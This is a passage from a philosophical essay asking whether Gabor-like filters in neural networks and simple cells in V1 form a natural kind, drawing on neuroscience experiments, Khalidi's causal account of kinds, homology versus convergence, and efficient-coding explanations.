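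A cell can be insensitive to position if it squares the two outputs of such a pair and adds them. The 7 by 7 cosine filter from the worked example gives 4.63 when a bright bar lies on its centre, and 0, −2.81 and 0 when the bar is one, two and three pixels to the side. The matching sine filter gives 0, 4.08, 0 and −1.50. The square root of the summed squares is 4.63, 4.08, 2.81 and 1.50, which falls smoothly with no zeros. With an opposite-signed pair like those in InceptionV1, such as the cosine filter and its negative, the response would still be zero when the bar is one pixel to the side.

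Gabor filters describe many V1 cells poorly. Researchers test models of these cells by predicting responses to photographs that were not used to fit the models. They count only the explainable variance, the part of the response that repeats when the same picture is shown again. In 2019 Santiago Cadena and colleagues used this method to compare four models of V1 neurons in awake macaques: a model with one filter per cell, a bank of Gabor filters with simulated complex cells, a network trained directly on the recordings, and a model that used the features of a version of VGG trained to recognize objects. The two network models did about equally well, and both outperformed the filter-based models.

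This result gives some support to the natural-kind view, since a network trained to classify photographs helped predict the responses of monkey neurons. But the best predictions came from a layer several steps into VGG, not from the first layer, which acts on pixels. Cadena and colleagues concluded that a good model of V1 must apply several nonlinear steps to the image. If they are right, the counterpart of a V1 cell in a network like VGG is a combination of units in a middle layer. The method also predicts each neuron from its own weighted sum of many network units, so a good prediction doesn't show that any single unit resembles a single cell. Scores of this kind can also be fragile, as Leutenegger's revised comparison with human V1 showed.

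Experiments have also found V1 cells that respond most strongly to patterns other than stripes. In 2018 Shiming Tang's group imaged large numbers of cells in the upper layers of V1 in awake macaques and reported that many responded more strongly to corners, curves and other more complex patterns than to straight lines or gratings. The following year Edgar Walker and colleagues trained a network to predict the responses of thousands of neurons in mouse V1, used it to design the image that should excite each neuron most, and showed these images to the same mice. These images excited the neurons more than control images did. They had complex features that are common in natural scenes, and Walker and colleagues wrote that they differed strikingly from Gabor functions.

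Part of this could be a difference between species. Mice see much less sharply than monkeys, and their V1 lacks the orderly columns of cells with similar preferred angles that cats and monkeys have. But the evidence from Tang's group suggests that species differences are not the whole explanation. The methods also matter. Reverse correlation finds the best linear description of a cell, so it returns a simple filter even for a cell with more complicated preferences. The Gabor fits from the 1980s used only cells that had first passed a test for behaving linearly, so they describe simple cells fairly well but are a poor guide to what proportion of V1 is Gabor-like.

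### Filters that form before the eyes open

AlexNet learned its filters from training images, but Hubel and Wiesel found in the 1960s that kittens with no visual experience already have cells that respond best to particular orientations, and they later found the same in newborn monkeys. Visual experience therefore cannot play quite the same role in an animal as training images do in a network, at least in forming the initial filters.

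Before an animal can see, spontaneous activity in its retina may take the place of images. In many mammals, waves of this activity sweep across the retina, and nearby cells fire together as a wave passes. The brain therefore receives input with local correlations and moving boundaries. In 2008 Mark Albert, Adam Schnabel and David Field simulated patterns with similar statistics and looked for an efficient code for them, much as Olshausen and Field had done with photographs. The resulting filters resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. Albert and his colleagues proposed that the animal uses one learning strategy, first on activity it generates itself and then on what it sees.

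This proposal keeps the image-statistics view largely intact, except that the relevant statistics are those of the waves. Evolution is the obvious explanation for why those statistics suit natural scenes, because animals whose early activity prepared them badly would have had to relearn more after birth. Linsker's simulation suggests a simpler explanation for orientation selectivity, in which random activity and local wiring are enough. Blocking electrical activity in the visual cortex of young ferrets prevents orientation selectivity from maturing, so activity matters, but this experiment can't show whether the pattern of activity carries the information or the cells just need to be active.

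Rearing experiments test how far vision can change the filters afterwards. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens in the dark except for periods inside a cylinder painted with either vertical or horizontal stripes. The cats ended up with few or no cells that preferred the orientation they had not seen. This closely resembles Baradad and colleagues' network, which learned only horizontal and vertical structure from upright squares. Later studies found a smaller effect. Frank Sengpiel and colleagues reported in 1999 that in stripe-reared cats, up to twice as much of the cortical surface preferred the orientation they had experienced, but cells that preferred other orientations remained.

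Two processes could produce such a shift. Visual experience might change the preferences of individual cells, so that one that preferred horizontal lines comes to prefer vertical ones, as happens to a filter in training. Or it might preserve cells with a useful preference while the rest lose their connections or fall silent. Cells that prefer unseen orientations persist, so experience does not create the filters from nothing, but an expansion to twice the area is hard to explain by losses alone. Long periods without patterned vision also degrade the selectivity present at birth. In cats, then, visual experience seems to maintain and adjust the filters, whereas in a network it creates them.

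A defender of the natural-kind view can say that natural selection adjusted the cat's visual system to scenes full of edges, as gradient descent did for AlexNet. Genes can store the result as instructions for wiring and spontaneous activity, without specifying each weight. This is plausible, and it would give V1 cells and network filters a common cause in the world, though not a common mechanism. It is hard to test, since we can't repeat the evolution of cats among images without edges. A more practical experiment would change the statistics of the retinal waves in a young animal. If its cells then developed orientation preferences that followed the altered waves, the waves would be playing the role of training images. If the preferences formed as usual, the wiring would be the better explanation.

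## Does a common cause in the images count against a natural kind?

Gabor-like filters could be both a natural kind and a consequence of image statistics, unless a group stops being a natural kind once an outside cause explains why its members are alike. An outside cause seems to rule out some groups, but it clearly doesn't rule out others.

### The imprint argument

Few people would call the footprints left by one make of boot a natural kind, even though they all have the same tread pattern and someone who has studied a few can predict the next. The prints are alike only because the boots are, and you can learn nearly everything the prints have in common by looking at the boot.

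A sceptic can say the same about the filters. Photographs contain edges, and systems that learn from photographs tend to develop edge filters, whereas training on Kataoka and colleagues' fractals produced visibly different ones. If the images fully explain the filters, the filters are only a by-product, and the natural kind, if there is one, is the edge structure of scenes.

Suppose, for example, that 90 per cent of networks trained on photographs learn Gabor-like filters, but only 10 per cent of those trained on some other type of image do. Someone trains two networks on the same images without revealing which type, and each type is equally likely. An observer should give the second network a 50 per cent chance of having the filters. If the first network turns out to have them, the chance rises to 82 per cent, because the images were probably photographs. But an observer who knew from the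 start that they were photographs should say 90 per cent, whatever the first network turns out to have. One network's filters are therefore evidence about another's only because they are evidence about the images.

Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, gives an example that seems to support the sceptic. A factory mass-produces useless widgets from one blueprint. In one version, the widgets all have the same weight and length, so an observer could perhaps predict the length from the weight. Khalidi still considers them weak candidates for a natural kind, because the blueprint causes each property separately and the properties neither cause one another nor combine to cause anything else.

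### Why gold survives the same argument

Khalidi keeps Boyd's idea that kinds reflect causes in the world, but drops the requirements of a mechanism and homeostasis, because nothing like a feedback process holds the properties of gold together. On his account, a kind has core properties that cause others, which may cause still more, usually with the help of background conditions. Gold's core properties are its atomic number, 79, and one of the few mass numbers that make the nucleus stable. When enough such atoms come together, they produce gold's colour, density and melting point of 1,337 kelvin.

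A chemist can predict gold's melting point from its colour, lustre and malleability because all four have a common cause, gold's atomic structure. Once the chemist knows that structure, the colour adds no information about the melting point, just as the photographs made the other clues redundant in the example of the two networks. Nobody concludes from this that gold isn't a natural kind, so the same redundancy can't count against the filters.

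One difference remains, which is that gold's core property is inside every sample, while the images are outside the network. But Khalidi allows core properties to be external or functional. He also recognises kinds that scientists define mainly by causal history, such as meteorites and sedimentary rock. Sedimentary rock is a consequence of how sediment settled, and it is useful to geologists partly because they can infer past conditions from it. Filters support similar inferences. Features that respond only to horizontal and vertical structure, like those in Baradad and colleagues' network, suggest that the training images contained little else.

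The filters' properties are also more closely linked than the widgets'. The factory could change a widget's length without changing its colour, but in sparse coding and ICA a single pressure towards heavy-tailed outputs makes a filter small, elongated and band-pass all at once. The resulting rare, strong responses are useful to later stages. Other properties depend on background conditions. InceptionV1's filters come in opposite-signed pairs probably because the network discards negative outputs. A vision transformer's patch embedding keeps negative outputs, so there is less reason to expect such pairs in its filters.

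Some of the filters' predictable properties are not evidence that they form a natural kind. A filter's response to stripes follows from its weights by arithmetic, so predicting it is like predicting that a widget has the length in its blueprint. Khalidi also thinks that artefacts without a function are at best weak candidates for natural kinds, and the evidence that the filters have a function varies between networks. The choice of first-layer filters affected accuracy in AlexNet but hardly at all in Chowers and Weiss's deeper VGG networks, so the filters learned by those VGG networks are more like the widgets than AlexNet's are.

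Khalidi treats being a natural kind as a matter of degree, which suits this mixed evidence. A kind can support predictions that rarely fail, as electrons do, or a wide range of predictions with exceptions, as tigers do. Gabor-like filters do moderately well on both reliability and range. They support a few further predictions, most of which hold only for networks that have wide first-layer windows and were trained for a long time on photographs.

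The imprint argument also falsely assumes that the images alone explain the filters. From the same photographs, PCA learns waves, symmetric whitening learns spots and ICA learns edges, and each result is a consequence of image statistics. The common cause must therefore include the learner's response to more than correlations. This gives the defender a more specific cause to cite than exposure to photographs, and it makes "simply a consequence of image statistics" an inaccurate description of the filters.

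### Likeness by descent and likeness by convergence

Biologists distinguish homologous traits, which derive from a common ancestor, from analogues, which are similar but evolved separately. A bat's wing and a human arm are homologous because both derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor, although they do different jobs. A bird's wing and an insect's wing are analogues that do the same job, as are the camera-like eyes of vertebrates and octopuses. Biologists call the similarity between analogues convergent.

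Homologous traits have the stronger claim to be natural kinds. In *The importance of homology*, Brigandt and Griffiths consider homology as important a notion of natural kind in biology as species. In *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, Griffiths argues that biologists identify the parts of organisms fundamentally by homology, not by the function natural selection favoured them for. Descent also gives reason to expect further similarities, because relatives inherit many features together. The blog post *phylogeny induction and the straight rule of homology* adds that one failed prediction doesn't discredit a group based on descent, since the group rests on the whole set of shared inherited traits.

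Shared history can unite things that look very different. Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen objected in 2005 that Boyd's clusters suit species badly, partly because members of one species can differ so much. Khalidi notes that in some species males and females have very few properties in common and are grouped together because of their shared history. Someone who gives history this much weight will not group separate lineages together just because they look alike.

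Ruth Millikan's historical kinds, which she also calls copied kinds, would exclude many convergent traits for a similar reason. Their members are copied from one another or from a common model, arise in the same ongoing environment, and serve some function that helps explain why the copying continues. Millikan contrasts them with kinds like gold, whose members are alike because of natural laws. Khalidi thinks she exaggerates the contrast, because copying is a causal process too. He also lists marriage and money as social kinds, though he observes that they seem to have arisen independently in different societies.

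Some papers also defend kinds that include convergent traits. In *Cladistic Classification and Functional Explanation*, Griffiths explores whether biologists could classify traits by descent, as they do species. He says that functional categories are valuable to biology, if at all, because they are more general and bring separate homologues together. *Are Homologies (SE or CR) Function Free?* quotes this point and goes further, arguing that many important biological kinds, including homologous ones, are partly defined by the functions for which selection favoured them. *Cladism, Monophyly and Natural Kinds* also takes a liberal view, but for a different reason. It counts a group as real if it helps explain things, and denies that shared ancestry is necessary or sufficient for that.

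Different pairs of Gabor-like filters fall on different sides of this distinction. Cats and monkeys both inherited a primary visual cortex from early mammals, so descent probably accounts for some of the likeness between their simple cells. Engineers often start a new network from the weights of a trained one, which copies its filters. Two networks trained from separate random weights share a design but did not inherit their filters.

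The likeness between V1 cells and network filters is mostly convergence, though not entirely independent. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled the neocognitron, a 1980 forerunner of convolutional networks, on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells, so engineers took the idea of small, repeated filters partly from the cortex. However, they did not copy the weights, and sparse coding produced similar filters without convolution.

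Convergence supports some inferences and not others. Someone who knew only human eyes could correctly predict that an octopus's eye has a lens that focuses light on a sensitive surface, because forming an image requires something like a lens. But they would wrongly predict a blind spot. Human eyes have one because the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and must pass through the retina to leave the eye. Forming an image doesn't require this wiring, and an octopus's fibres leave from behind the cells.

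As with wings, some inferences between networks and V1 succeed and others fail. Both have localised, oriented filters covering a range of angles and scales, but the number of stripes, the share of blob-like filters and the way some cells' stripes shift during a response don't carry over. If convergent traits can be kinds, these filters are about as good a case as wings. A biologist who accepts only kinds based on descent would have to classify the cortical cells and the network filters separately.

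### Explaining the filters without a mechanism

Boyd's account requires a mechanism that keeps a kind's properties together, and it is hard to name one that a cat's brain and AlexNet share. But the best explanation of the filters may not describe a mechanism. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* distinguishes three explanations of a simple cell. The cell's connections explain how it responds, its receptive field describes what it computes, and the goal of the processing, such as efficient coding, explains why. Two systems with different connections could share an explanation based on their goal.

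Chirimuuta (2018), in *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience*, argues that some efficient-coding explanations are closely analogous to non-causal explanations in physics and biology, and uses the Gabor model as a test case. She had argued in 2014 that the model is explanatory even though no term in its formula stands for a part of a neuron or circuit. Mechanists, who hold that neuroscience explains by describing parts and their activities, would regard such a formula as a mere summary of data. Chirimuuta replied that it helps explain why simple cells have elongated, striped fields, because fields of that shape keep the joint uncertainty about position and spatial frequency low. On this explanation, if V1 had no use for information about frequency, its fields should minimise uncertainty about position alone.

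In 2014 Chirimuuta still counted such explanations as causal in a broad sense, because experimenters can change the input and observe whether the code changes. The later argument is that although an experimenter can raise a kitten among stripes, no experiment could change Gabor's bound of 1/(4π). An explanation that relies on the bound therefore relies on something that isn't a cause.

Several philosophers have tried to reconcile this with mechanism. According to Fuentes (2023), in *Efficient Mechanisms*, Wajnerman Paz replied in 2017 that judging whether a strategy is optimal requires explaining how the system carries it out, so every such explanation has a mechanistic part. Fuentes goes further and makes efficiency part of the mechanism's function, so that a full explanation covers both how the system performs the function and why it does so in that way. The two sides may be closer than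 they sound, since Barberis (2017), in *Mechanism, Explanatory Pluralism and Efficient Coding Explanation in Neuroscience*, describes the critics of mechanism as accepting that mechanistic research is important, perhaps even central, but insisting that it isn't the only kind.

Gabor's bound is a poor example for either side because it doesn't explain the bandwidth of simple cells. Sparse coding explains more, and its explanation is at least partly causal, since changing the images changes the patterns.

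If Chirimuuta is right, these filters need not share a mechanism to form a natural kind, since the same goal could explain similar filters in systems that work quite differently. Slater, who asks only for stable clusters of properties, could accept this without changing his account. Khalidi could not accept all of it, because his account of kinds requires causes. On his account, the images and the learning process could serve as the core of a kind, but the mathematical link between a filter's size and its bandwidth could not.

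Fuentes's proposal also needs care when applied to networks. He builds on Gualtiero Piccinini's account, in which a thing's function is its regular contribution to the goals of organisms, so artefacts as well as organs can have functions. A network's first layer could therefore share a function with V1. But Fuentes's notion of an efficient function requires an optimal strategy, usually one that balances performance against resources. AlexNet's training penalises errors and large weights, but not activity. Its filters might have the same function as simple cells without being efficient in this sense.

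Chirimuuta (2024) argues that neuroscientific theories have captured only partial truths because the brain is so complex. The concept of a simple cell seems to be one of these, since a single filter predicts many V1 neurons poorly. A network filter that matches a simple cell may therefore be partly matching a simplification that vision scientists made.

### Three candidates for the kind

So far we have assumed that the members of the kind are filters of a certain shape. The kind might instead consist of solutions to a coding problem, or of the structure in images that the filters respond to. Each choice supports different inferences.

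If the kind is the **filter shape**, its members include simple cells, AlexNet's oriented filters and the Gabor filters that engineers install by hand. Knowing the shape makes it possible to replace a learned filter with a formula with little loss, as Alekseev and Bobe did in AlexNet. But little can be inferred from the shape about a filter's origin, since Linsker's oriented cells developed from noise and hand-installed filters weren't learned at all. A grouping that mixes such different origins is the most vulnerable to the comparison with jade. Little can be inferred about the rest of the layer either, since a single well-shaped filter could belong to a useful bank or to a nearly random one.

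If the kind is the **solution to a coding problem**, its members are whole sets of filters that describe some input with a few strong responses. Researchers can then work out which filters should emerge for a new kind of input, as Lewicki did for animal calls and other natural sounds. This definition also explains why the filters in a set cover different angles and scales. But Lewicki's sound filters have no orientation, so the kind would be much broader than "Gabor-like", and photographs would merely be the input for which the filters look like edge detectors.

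The coding problem is also hard to state in a way that covers every case. Rehn and Sommer got different mixtures of filter shapes from hard and soft sparseness, though both are reasonable goals. Classifiers have no explicit coding goal. Ricci and colleagues found that AlexNet's filters move towards non-Gaussian directions, which suggests that training a classifier solves a similar problem, but only in networks that learn clear filters.

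If the kind is the **structure in images**, its members are scenes or patches with sharp, locally straight boundaries at many scales. This candidate supports predictions about systems not yet built, if they learn in a suitable way. It also raises the question of whether other images, such as satellite pictures, have similar statistics. It isn't enough to predict what a particular learner will do with the structure, as PCA's waves show, and by itself it doesn't explain why a cat has oriented cells before it has seen anything.

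The coding solution seems the best of the three for inferences between brains and networks, because it combines the images with what the learner does with them. It leaves out the exact filter shape, but that is where brains and networks match least well. The other two candidates are still useful for narrower purposes. An engineer choosing a first layer needs to know the shape, and someone deciding whether to reuse a trained layer on X-rays needs to know about the images.

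### From the first layer to deeper features

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues took the recurrence of Gabor filters as evidence that deeper features recur too. This inference assumes that the first layer is representative of the network, but there are several reasons to think it is the easiest case for recurrence.

A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels and may then set negative results to zero. Two networks trained on the same photographs therefore learn their first-layer filters from the same set of possible weighted sums and the same input statistics. The input to a fourth-layer unit has passed through three earlier layers, which already differ between the networks. Li and colleagues accordingly found far fewer matching units across their four AlexNets in the fourth layer than in the first.

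The mathematics of ICA shows why linearity matters. If an image is a weighted sum of independent causes, and no more than one of them is Gaussian, the causes are determined apart from their order, sign and scale. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this uniqueness is lost when the mixing can be non-linear. For example, two independent, equally spread Gaussian causes form a round cloud of points when plotted against each other. Rotating each point about the centre by 90 degrees for every unit of distance from it moves (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (2, 0) to (−2, 0). The cloud keeps the same distribution, so the new coordinates are also independent, but each one mixes the two original causes. The same method works for other continuous causes, because stretching and squeezing each scale separately can make them Gaussian.

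A deep network trained only to find independent features would therefore have many equally good solutions. Real networks have other constraints, including their labels and the limited set of functions they can easily learn, and these may lead separate networks to similar features. These constraints come from the task and the network's design, so the recurrence of features in deeper layers would depend on more than the images.

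Asano and colleagues trained AlexNet on a single photograph and found that deeper layers also need more varied images. Almost any detailed photograph contains edges at many angles and scales, so a network can learn edge filters from nearly any collection of photographs, though collections can easily differ in whether they contain dogs.

The explanation from images offers some support for universality a little deeper in the network. Curved outlines and changes of texture are also common in most scenes, so detecting them is useful in a network that combines edge filters. This makes it more plausible that curve detectors would recur in networks trained on photographs of places than that dog detectors would. Cadena and colleagues also found that a middle layer of VGG predicted V1 responses well, which suggests that agreement between brains and networks isn't confined to the first layer. These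 are reasons to look for recurring features, but the direct evidence that they recur comes mostly from convolutional classifiers and is still much narrower than it is for edges.
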